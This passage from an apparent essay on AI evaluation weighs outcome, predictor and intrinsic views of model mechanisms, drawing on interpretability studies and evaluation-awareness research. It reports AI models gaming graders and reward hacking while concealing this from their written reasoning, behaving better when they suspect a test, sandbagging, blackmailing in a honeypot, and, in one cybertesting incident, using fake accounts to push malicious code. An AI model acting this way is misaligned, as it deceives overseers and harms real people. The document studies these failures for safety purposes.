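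One experiment tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that rewarded it for solving problems and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't complete its task without it. Early in the run, two copies of the model that had learned different things about the grader behaved much alike. Late in the run, the model's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Its honest answers in an ordinary test might therefore show only that it expected honesty to be rewarded.

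This method is closer to what Isserow does when she asks whether a woman would still have rescued her poodle without an audience. It also gave the right result on short programming tasks when the researchers applied it to models they had trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. But it still relies on behaviour, and it doesn't distinguish a model that seeks the grader's approval as an end in itself from one that seeks it to protect some other goal.

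## Experiments that use internal mechanisms to predict errors

Other researchers study a model's internal activity or written reasoning instead of its training text. They test whether measurements of these help predict mistakes that the model's past answers give no sign of. The predictor view holds only if such measurements work at least some of the time.

### Finding a variable by swapping activations

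Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, looked for variables that a language model computes on the way to its answer. In one task, the model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two limits. A sensible method would check whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one, and answer "yes" only if both are true.

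To find out whether and where a model makes the lower-limit check, the researchers swap *activations*, the numbers that the parts of a network produce while processing an input. With invented prices, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on a question whose answer is yes, such as whether a $7 item costs between $5 and $10.
2. Run it on another question with the same limits and a price of $3. Record the activations that might hold the result of the lower-limit check.
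3. Run the $7 question again, but replace those activations with the recorded ones. If they hold the result of the check, the model should now answer no, although the text in front of it still says $7.
4. Do the same with a price of $12 in place of $3. This price passes the lower-limit check and fails only the other one, so the swap should leave the answer at yes. If the answer changes to no, the activations probably hold the final answer and not the check.
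5. Try many such pairs, and adjust which activations to swap until the results match these predictions as often as possible.

The relevant activations need not belong to particular neurons, the network's individual units. If r is the list of all activations at some place in the network, the swap produces

r_new = (I − QᵀQ) r_first + QᵀQ r_second.

QᵀQ picks out the part of the list that lies along certain directions, and I − QᵀQ keeps everything else from the first question. The search adjusts only Q, which sets those directions, so the language model stays the same.

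*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) illustrates how swapping activations can reveal more than switching them off. Setting 12 selected neurons in a small model to zero cut its preference for the right answer to questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons made almost no difference. Replacing the 12 neurons' values with values from questions about other capitals also made almost no difference, because the values hardly varied from one question to the next. The model depended on these neurons, but they seemed to hold no information about any particular city.

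### From a swap to a prediction

Huang and colleagues use a variable inside the model to predict whether its answers are correct, by a method they call *counterfactual simulation*. They copy the variable's value from the model's processing of a new question into its processing of several familiar questions that it answered correctly. They then check whether the model gives the answers they expect from their account of the mechanism. In the simplest version, they work out the expected answers from the model's own answer to the new question, so they don't need to know the right one. If the copied value consistently has the expected effect, the model has probably solved the new question by its usual method. If not, it may have reached its answer in some other way, and the answer deserves less trust.

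The team measured success by AUC-ROC, the metric also used for the pneumonia network. Here it is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It measures only how well the method ranks answers, so a user would still have to choose the score below which to reject an answer.

The experiments mainly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and covered five tasks: comparing prices, working out which person in a sentence receives something, recalling facts, answering multiple-choice questions from the broad MMLU test, and following instructions in the UnlearnHP test. Each task also had two shifted versions, with changes chosen because they noticeably reduced the model's accuracy.

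Counterfactual simulation gave the best predictions in eight of these ten settings and improved the average score by 13.84% over earlier methods. The table compares it with the model's confidence (the probability the model assigns to its own answer) in one shifted setting for each task. Where the team tried several versions of a method, the table gives the best score.

| Task | What changed | Confidence | Counterfactual simulation |
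|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing prices | Currency format | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Identifying the recipient | Language | 0.767 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts | Worked examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.931 |
| MMLU | Added distracting text | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP | Greater length | 0.931 | 0.860 |

The method had no clear advantage on MMLU. On the ordinary questions, confidence did slightly better (0.810 against 0.785). Huang and colleagues think this is because MMLU mixes subjects such as international law and abstract algebra, whose questions have little in common except the multiple-choice format, so the team knew only a small part of how the model answers them. This is a serious limitation because people most need warnings about open-ended tasks such as triage, where nobody knows the mechanism in advance.

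Some internal evidence became unreliable under distribution shift. A classifier that used the model's activity at the end of the prompt scored 0.822 on the familiar version of the recipient task but 0.444 on a reworded version, which is worse than guessing. Huang and colleagues conclude that internal features are reliable signals only if the model uses them to produce its answers.

### Signs that are not causes

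The bracket networks that Li and colleagues trained complicate this conclusion. These networks gave the same answers on familiar strings but followed different rules on new ones. In some of them, an attention head (a component that controls how much a network draws on each position in a text) singled out the places where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. A network must detect such places somehow to apply the nesting rule. Networks with such a head usually applied that rule to new strings, so the team could predict their behaviour from internal activity on familiar strings alone.

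The team then forced every head to attend equally to all positions. Networks with one type of these heads applied the nesting rule less often, which suggests that the heads had been helping. Networks with another type applied it more often, so those heads were a good predictor of the nesting rule even though they interfered with it. The intervention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, so a researcher who tested only those strings might have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

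The two studies are compatible because they predict different things. Huang and colleagues predict which of a single model's answers are wrong, while Li and colleagues predict which of many similar networks will follow a given rule. A feature can be useful for the second purpose without causing the behaviour, but establishing the correlation requires a large collection of comparable networks, which a hospital with one assistant doesn't have. On the predictor view, heads that hinder the rule are valuable as evidence of whether a network will follow it, but not as a means of getting it to do so.

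### Wrong in the middle, right at the end

A language model computes its answer in successive stages called layers. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng (2026) tested 17 language models on pairs of short texts that differed in one element, such as a negation, that reversed the right answer. At each layer, Deng estimated which of two answers the unfinished computation favoured. In many cases the middle layers favoured the wrong answer and only the late layers corrected it, a pattern Deng calls a "wrong-dip". Copying middle-layer activity into the model's processing of a neutral text pushed the model towards the wrong answer, so the dip was not just an artefact of the measurement.

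The models gave the right answer at least 97% of the time, but their dips differed in ways that could not be seen from their accuracy. Fine-tuning to follow instructions made the dips deeper in Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion parameters or more, and slightly shallower in Llama-3-8B.

If late layers correct earlier mistakes, weakening them should bring the mistakes back. Deng tested this by reducing the influence of the last 15% of layers. On questions about who did what to whom, a 7-billion-parameter model changed its answers on 29.3% of the items with the deepest dips and 3.4% of those with the shallowest. In some smaller models, items with deep dips were also three to seven times as likely to fail when Deng compressed the late layers by simplifying their weights.

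However, the dip did not predict which answers would go wrong after quantisation, which rounds weights to fewer digits throughout the network. The model's confidence in its final answer predicted those errors better. The dip also did not predict sensitivity to rewording. In the smallest model, it had a correlation of only about 0.08 with how often an answer changed when Deng altered the start of the prompt. The dip therefore measures vulnerability to particular kinds of damage rather than general fragility.

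Deng also fine-tuned two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same examples, one of them with a penalty for favouring wrong answers in the middle layers. On new questions, accuracy was 100% without the penalty and 99.6% with it. After Deng compressed the middle layers, average accuracy was 87.2% without the penalty and 94.3% with it. The version with the penalty did better in all three repetitions, though the difference was statistically significant in only two. This is close to an ideal test of the predictor view, because Deng changed the internals, left the answers nearly the same, and found a difference in robustness. The result fits less well with the rest of the study, where the dip mainly predicted vulnerability to damage in the late layers. Compressing those layers barely affected either version.

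This single-author study covers models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most of its evidence comes from short texts with two possible answers. When models wrote free-text answers to more natural questions, their answers changed on 50% of the deep-dip items and 36% of the shallow ones after Deng weakened the late layers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A dip is also not necessarily a deviant route, since correcting a provisional answer may be a good way to reach the final one as long as the layers that make the correction are intact.

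### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Reading what a model writes is easier than measuring its activations. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) collected 10,734 step-by-step solutions from three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, covering mathematics, science and questions that require combining several facts. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of the correct answers came with reasoning that Advani classed as flawed.

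Other language models scored each step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if it was partly flawed and 0 if it was wrong. A solution counted as flawed if its average score was below 0.8, so one wrong step is enough to fail a four-step solution (0.75) but not a six-step one (0.83). The main text and the appendix also name different judges and different settings for generating the solutions, and the appendix describes a yes-or-no question instead of the three-point scale. The exact percentages are therefore doubtful, though the problem is plausibly common.

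Advani's opening example shows why such results are hard to interpret. Asked for 15% of 80, a model writes that 80 × 0.2 = 12. The answer is right, but 80 × 0.2 is 16, so the model cannot have got 12 by correctly doing the calculation it wrote. It may have computed the answer by a sound method and described that method badly. Advani also doesn't test whether models with flawed reasoning make more mistakes later, which we would need to know to judge whether the flaws matter on the predictor view.

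In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested models on ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles in which a solver sees a few coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The team asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid, then sorted the rules by hand into three groups: those that matched the designers' intention, those that fitted the examples in an unintended way, and those that did not fit the examples. When four members of the team independently classified a sample, any two of them agreed on about 85% of the rules.

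OpenAI's o3 solved 75.6% of the puzzles when it received the grids as text and could run code, compared with 73% for people. But it gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of its correct grids, compared with about 7% for people. The comparison is not entirely fair, because people saw pictures while the models received numbers standing for colours, which makes rules about numbers more likely. The team also could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave for correct grids.

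Two puzzles show how an unintended rule can succeed or fail. In the first, the solver has to find the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the rarest colours, sorting them by code number and taking the second, which happened to give the right answer. In the other, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

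In over 90% of the cases the team checked, the stated rule matched the grid that the model produced. This is evidence, though not proof, that the models used the rules they stated. Accuracy could also understate how well models reasoned. When o3 saw the puzzles as images, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29.2%.

A rule that works by luck should be easier to catch when it is tried on more grids. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The most accurate model they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got about 63% of the individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. These two figures would be about the same if models either had a rule that always worked or had none. Some of the gap may come from models that found the intended rule but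 made mistakes applying it. Still, the test exposes unreliable methods without anyone having to interpret the models' reasoning.

There is some evidence that training a model to give better reasons improves its later results. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, studied models that judge which of two responses is better. They broke down human experts' explanations into specific reasons and had a language model count how many of these each judge also gave. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the better response about equally often, but o3-mini's score for matching the experts' reasons was almost 50% lower. In one example, both correctly preferred the second of two sets of advertisements. The experts and o3 noticed that the first set broke a length limit and left out the product's name, while o3-mini praised the second set's emoji and labels.

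Wang and colleagues then trained judges with a reward that depended on both the right choice and the right reasons. These judges did 3% better on one test and 7% better on another than judges rewarded only for the right choice. As with *Teaching Claude Why*, the improvement doesn't show that the models had adopted the reasons they were taught.

### Many accounts of one network

Predicting behaviour from a mechanism requires a description of the mechanism, and several descriptions may fit equally well, a problem called *non-identifiability*. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied it in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network computed XOR, which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or by checking whether the inputs are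 equal and reversing the result.

The team looked for circuits, parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest, and found 85 that did so perfectly. Each circuit had an average of about 536 interpretations in terms of logical steps, making more than 45,000 in total, most of them incompatible with one another. The team also started with two possible algorithms and used activation swapping to look for them in the network. Both fitted perfectly, in a total of 159 different ways. Larger networks allowed even more interpretations, although training a network on several functions at once reduced the number.

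These accounts describe the same network, with the same weights, but it is unclear which simplified description is correct. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone with practical aims may not care which is correct, as long as each account predicts the network's behaviour or helps people control it. They compare this with classical mechanics, which physicists can formulate in two ways that assume different underlying entities but make the same predictions.

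This reply is convincing when the accounts make the same predictions. The XOR network has only four basic inputs, so all the accounts that fit them predict the same answers. They may still make different predictions about what would happen if an engineer removed a connection or retrained the network. The problem is worse for a language model because nobody can test every input. Two accounts may both fit everything researchers have tried and then make different predictions about the next patient. The predictor view would then face the problem that looking inside was supposed to solve, because the evidence would again fit more than one prediction.

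Evidence from real language models is somewhat reassuring. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, varying how common the copied words were. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare words also worked for common ones and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits achieved at least 99% of their performance. The differences therefore seemed to come from the search method, not from different computations. The team also built small networks that were known to use two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so the result may not generalize.

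Yavuz found a mixture of the two. The experiments used questions that require two steps, such as a riddle whose answer is Scar, the villain of *The Lion King*, and whose intermediate step is Simba. Copying the values of 12 neurons from a question about the film's main character usually made the models prefer the intermediate answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where this worked, two groups with no neurons in common could each produce the change. The effects carried over to rewordings of the same question but were much weaker on other questions. Knowing how a model answers one riddle may therefore be of little help in predicting how it will answer another.

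Non-identifiability may be a greater threat to the intrinsic view, because its defenders can't appeal to prediction instead. If a system's mechanism matters in itself, there has to be a fact about what that mechanism is. There probably is one for the two triage assistants. Several circuits might carry out the same check of the symptoms, but if the table is removed, an assistant that relies on symptoms should behave differently from one that relies on tables. It is harder to say whether there is such a fact about motives. An assistant that wants its patients to recover and one that wants high ratings might behave alike in every situation anyone can arrange, and nobody yet knows whether examining their circuits would show which was which.

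## Good behaviour that depends on being tested or on lacking ability

A model may behave well because it recognises that it is being tested, or because it lacks the ability to do serious harm. Either explanation could apply to today's most advanced models, and both are easier to investigate than whether an assistant cares about its patients or its ratings.

### When a model recognises the test

Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and switch to a cleaner mode, so they passed the tests but polluted on the road. A language model could similarly detect honeypot evaluations and behave well only during them, though it might learn to do this in training without anyone intending it.

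Apollo Research (2026), which tests AI models for deception, defines evaluation awareness as the ability to tell tests from real use *and* to behave differently as a result. These two abilities are better treated separately, because a model could be highly aware of tests and still behave the same in them, like a driver who notices a speed camera but is already within the limit. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema, a writer on the forum LessWrong, uses "evaluation invariance" for how far a model's behaviour stays the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

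A model that suspects it is being tested may score well because it always behaves that way or because the suspicion made it behave better. A bad score is ambiguous too, since a model that thinks a scenario is fictional might do things it would never do to real people. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic tries to prevent both problems by asking Claude to act consistently and "behave as if the consequences may be real".

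The ambiguity now affects most of the evidence from some tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Help Net Security reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had also found the model voicing such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models, and that Anthropic thinks this makes the model's real behaviour harder to predict.

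Tests can provide much less evidence when a model suspects it is being tested. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test and misbehaves 5% of the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of 1,000 runs, only 40 runs can reveal the problem, and there is a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) that all 40 will be clean. If it never suspected a test, 1,000 clean runs would be practically impossible. The model may also have had little reason to misbehave in the 40 runs where it suspected nothing.

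That is a worst case, because it assumes that suspicion completely controls the model's behaviour. AISI's figure includes cases in which the model considered that it might be in a test, even if it then dismissed or ignored the possibility.

### Awareness without dependence

Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 came closer to measuring whether awareness of being tested affects behaviour. As cheema describes it, an investigator examined the model's internal activity with interpretability tools, and a judge model scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A transcript scored 6 or more only if there were signs that recognising a test had shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

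Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the change in the model's behaviour. This is a fair complaint. A model that suspects a test might ask for confirmation before deleting a file, or it might abandon a plan to sabotage its developers. The suspicion would have changed what the model did in both cases, but only the second would mean that the test had missed a serious danger.

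Counting a model's remarks about tests is even less informative. *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase mainly to the model refusing more often and wording its refusals differently, rather than to a large change in how it reasoned about tests.

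Evidence from a model's internal activity that it recognises tests has a similar limit. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The classifiers separated test prompts from prompts typical of real use, so the model encodes some difference between them. But that difference might be one of style, and a model can encode a cue without relying on it, as the triage models did with signs of an emergency.

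A more direct way to investigate dependence is to suppress the recognition and see whether the behaviour changes. The experiment would go roughly like this:

1. Find a pattern of internal activity that is strong when the model recognises a test and weak when it doesn't.
2. Run the model on a honeypot and record how often it misbehaves.
3. Run it again while weakening that pattern.
4. Run it a third time while weakening an unrelated pattern by the same amount, because any disturbance might make a model behave worse.

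If misbehaviour rises in the third step but not in the fourth, some of the good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic has studied this kind of suppression in Mythos Preview.

Neither result would be conclusive. If behaviour stays the same, the model may still recognise the test in some other way internally. If it gets worse, the suppressed pattern may have represented more than the thought "this is a test". Honeypots are suspicious situations, so the same pattern might also help a model notice that an email is a trap or that an order is improper. Suppressing it could then make the model careless, which the researchers would mistake for a hidden motive.

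Some evidence suggests that a model's awareness of being tested can increase without much effect on its behaviour. Anthropic's assessment of Claude Sonnet 5 found that the model voiced awareness of tests much more than earlier models had, and that its internal activity could largely be used to tell tests from real use. Yet this awareness had "so far shown only modest behavioral effects". This is a reason not to treat the 96% figure as proof that Mythos 5.2's good behaviour is put on for tests. But Sonnet 5 is less capable than Mythos 5.2, and a modest average effect could hide a large one in rare, dangerous situations.

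Neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in AISI's tests, but AISI couldn't rule out that awareness of the evaluation had affected their behaviour. Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6, so even if awareness affects behaviour, it doesn't guarantee good behaviour in tests.

### Better training or better detection

An incident in 2026 led to a dispute over these explanations. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network, and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model acted outside the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) recounts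 that the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Newer models behaved better in evaluations, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness of being tested. Both explanations fit the scores, and both could be partly true. If training changed what the models are disposed to do, the improvement should carry over to real use, but if the models only became better at spotting tests, it should shrink as tests become harder to recognise.

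More realistic tests can help show whether a model behaves well only because it knows it is being tested. Building on Petri, an open-source system for alignment evaluation, AISI has made a tool that simulates the environments in which people use models. If a model behaves equally well as the clues that it is being tested disappear, awareness becomes a less plausible explanation for its behaviour. But the testers have to know that the clues have disappeared, and a model that has stopped mentioning tests may still recognise them.

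### What a model writes about its reasons

Choosing between such explanations would be easier if a model's written reasoning reliably revealed why it acted. A training run at Google shows how that reasoning can differ from the model's actual reasons. The run involved *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a reward by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes how a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

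Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives further details, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released. During training:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Words associated with hacking in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Signs of hacking in the solutions | Rose by 26% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

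A developer who looked only at the model's reasoning might have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. If hacks increased in proportion to the signs of hacking, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1). On the same assumption, mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%. Much of the drop in vocabulary must therefore have come from the model saying less about each hack it mentioned.

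The penalty probably caused the change in wording, because the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run without it. That comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which might have happened anyway as the model learned what earned rewards.

Written reasoning still has some value, since the model mentioned almost two thirds of its hacks even at the end. But the result shows that training can change the reasons a model gives without improving its conduct. Training may affect remarks about tests in the same way. If developers rewarded a model for not mentioning that it suspected a test, the 96% figure might fall sharply while the model recognised tests as often as before.

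### Too weak to do much harm

An AI may also behave well because it is unable to misbehave. A shopkeeper whose customers weigh everything themselves will charge for the right amount whatever his motives, because he has no opportunity to cheat.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July. It cited limits on what the models could do covertly, evidence that they were unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, and safeguards that would probably prevent much of the harm if they did. These reasons are separate and would not all fail at the same time.

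Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They put less weight on safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

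The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks.

The argument from inability is strong because it doesn't require anyone to understand the model's motives. The probability that a model deliberately causes a catastrophe can be written as

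P(catastrophe) = P(tries) × P(succeeds | tries).

Since P(tries) can't be more than 1, the risk can't be greater than the chance that an attempt succeeds. If that chance is one in 100,000, the risk is no higher even if the model is certain to try, which is a guarantee that experiments on motives can't provide.

But the same formula shows why the reassurance is temporary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 20% chance of trying and a 0.1% chance of succeeding if it tries, so the risk is 0.02%. If a later version has the same motives but a 10% chance of success, the risk is 2%, a hundred times higher. The model's alignment was equally inadequate in both versions, but the earlier version was too weak for this to matter.

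Good behaviour that depends on being tested therefore fails under different conditions from good behaviour that depends on lacking ability. A model that behaves well only in tests may misbehave as soon as people start to use it, because the inputs change even though the system stays the same. A model that is safe only because it is too weak to do harm should remain safe in real use until somebody changes the system, by training it further or giving it better tools.

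Such changes are happening quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers models from July 2026, considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low. In observations dated 23 September, METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results can be checked, though it thought the new model probably could not fully automate AI research.

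These findings concern skill at research, not covert sabotage, so they don't show that the argument from inability has already failed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees with Anthropic that the risk from misalignment is still low for the newer model. He also cites METR's estimate that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. If that is right, each judgement that a model is too weak to be dangerous will go out of date sooner.

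Evaluation awareness can also undermine evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill. A model that recognises the test might deliberately do badly, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A low score would then be evidence of inability only if the model was trying, so the argument would still depend on its motives. Developers can compare the score with the model's performance in ordinary work, where it would have to hide the same skills consistently. But ordinary work rarely calls for dangerous skills that have few harmless uses, so deliberate failure at those would be harder to detect.

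## What each view implies for evaluation

Suppose a hospital has a month to evaluate a new triage assistant and can't run every check it would like. Which checks it should run depends partly on why mechanisms matter.

On the outcome-only view, the hospital should run tests that resemble its own work as closely as possible, with its own forms and a wide range of patients. Once the assistant is in use, staff should record its mistakes and near misses and compare them with other hospitals' records. Internal measurements could still help testers choose what to test. If they showed that the assistant encoded the page layout, testers could try new layouts, but only bad advice would count against the assistant.

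On the predictor view, the hospital should choose whichever check most reduces its uncertainty about conditions it hasn't tested. With harm and cost on the same scale,

value of a check = expected harm without it − expected harm with it − its cost.

The expected harm with the check is an average over its possible results, assuming the hospital responds sensibly to each. A check that could not affect the hospital's decision has no value, however much it reveals about the mechanism. An inspection of the assistant's circuits therefore has no special status compared with realistic tests or information about how the developer trained the assistant.

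On the intrinsic view, some questions remain even if we are certain how the assistant will behave. People who accept the argument from fair treatment will want to know whether it counts patients' ethnicity against them, even if this never changes the advice. People who accept the arguments from good will, fear or autonomy will want to know whether it cares about patients, whether it is afraid and whether its desires are its own, but these questions arise only if it has a mind. It is sensible for testers to start with ethnicity, because they can change a patient's recorded ethnicity and keep the symptoms the same. They may need to invent borderline cases, in which even a small influence would change the advice.

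All three views support realistic tests, incident records and new tests after every change, since even people who care about motives for their own sake want patients to be safe. Behaviour is never certain, so the predictor and intrinsic views will often call for the same checks. They differ on when to stop investigating. Once the hospital is sure enough of what an assistant will do, the predictor view gives it no reason to keep studying why.

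### Which check is worth more

If tests can reproduce the conditions of real use, realistic tests are usually worth more than internal checks. OpenAI has begun to simulate a model's deployment before release. Researchers take real conversations with an earlier model, delete its last response, have the new model write a replacement and grade the result. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) presents this as a supplement to targeted evaluations and deliberate attempts to provoke misbehaviour.

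According to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a digest of recent research, OpenAI looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations. Its predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.5 of the rates after release, though the worst were off by a factor of about ten. The simulations were also hard to tell from real conversations. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1% of them to look like tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all items in some artificial benchmarks.

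The method misses misbehaviour that occurs in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages, so a service that answered 100 million messages a day could have almost 500 cases daily that the simulation did not detect. The method also reuses messages people sent to an older model, and people may give a more capable model different tasks. A hospital could replay last year's cases in the same way, which would quickly expose B if the hospital's forms were plainer than those in B's original department.

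Some conditions are too rare or too dangerous to reproduce in a test, such as a real opportunity to sabotage a power grid. An internal check may then be more useful than another ordinary test. The same digest describes an Anthropic experiment with a blackmail honeypot in which a Claude model never resorted to blackmail but remarked in 71% of runs that it might be in a test. When researchers removed 28 internal patterns linked to that recognition, such remarks fell to 3% and the model resorted to blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The original result had probably missed some willingness to blackmail, though the same patterns may also help a model notice that an action is improper.

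Researchers need to measure an internal check's error rates before the hospital relies on it, and again when the inputs change, since one of the classifiers Huang and colleagues tested did worse than guessing on reworded inputs.

If the system will change, the most useful check is a behavioural test of the changed version. For example, engineers should test the compressed model that doctors will use, not only the full-sized one. A developer who lets customers download a model can't test their later changes, but can retrain and compress several copies before release and see which behaviour survives. This gives evidence about how the mechanism responds to change without anyone having to interpret it. Kutasov and colleagues ran a similar check. According to the digest, training a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AI systems cut blackmail from 65% to 19%,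 and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

| Situation | Most useful check | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Tests can reproduce real use | Realistic tests, followed by incident records | When the patients, the forms or people's use of the system change |
| Tests cannot reproduce real use | Internal checks with known error rates, and tests that vary the possible reasons for an answer | When inputs differ from those on which researchers validated the check |
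| The system will change | Tests of each new version, and trial changes before release | After all retraining and compression, and whenever the system gains abilities or tools |

As models become more capable, some evidence goes out of date sooner than the rest, especially the argument that a model is too weak to do much harm, which METR's reviewers mainly relied on.

### Looking for reasons in behaviour

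Testers can learn something about a system's reasons without looking inside it. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas et al., *Nature*, 2026) distinguishes *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. One obstacle to telling them apart is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it (the *facsimile problem*). The paper proposes adversarial tests, designed to expose imitation, and confirmatory tests, designed to find positive evidence of competence.

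UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of co-author Joshua May's university, describes what such tests might involve. The standard moral dilemmas and commentary on them are already in models' training data, so testers need new questions whose expected answers are hard to guess. They should also vary the wording and format, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice. Finally, they should change both morally relevant and irrelevant details. The answer should depend on whether a lie to a spouse is part of planning a surprise party, but not on whether it happens on a Monday or a Tuesday.

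The same method separates the two triage assistants:

| | Page with a table of vital signs | Page without a table |
|---|---|---|
| **Heart attack** | A and B both advise emergency care | Only A advises emergency care |
| **Sprained ankle** | Only B advises emergency care | Neither advises emergency care |

The original thousand cases came from the top left and bottom right of this grid, where A and B agree. Testers have to construct cases for the other two combinations, which they can do only if they already suspect that tables matter. An internal measurement could lead them to suspect this. The grid also doesn't show what an assistant is aiming at.

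Haas and colleagues give several reasons to test for competence. UAB Reporter quotes them as saying that competence is likely to be "the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale". This is the predictor view, and the claim is open to question wherever developers can simulate real use directly. They also think that showing how and why a model responds would help establish public trust, which could justify the tests even if the model's behaviour was already predictable. But the value would then lie in people's understanding, as in Vredenburgh's argument for a right to an explanation, and not in the mechanism. Their paper's abstract adds a purpose closer to the intrinsic view, justifying moral attributions to a model. May doesn't think current systems are morally competent, but he thinks future ones might be.

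Existing tests are far from this standard. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. All but one tested the models' verdicts, and 52 compared these with a reference answer, although reasonable people disagree about many moral questions. Thirty-three asked for justifications, but none investigated whether the justifications had determined the verdicts. Almost all the papers also described each case in a way that highlighted what mattered morally, which Snoswell and colleagues compare to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the last 1%.

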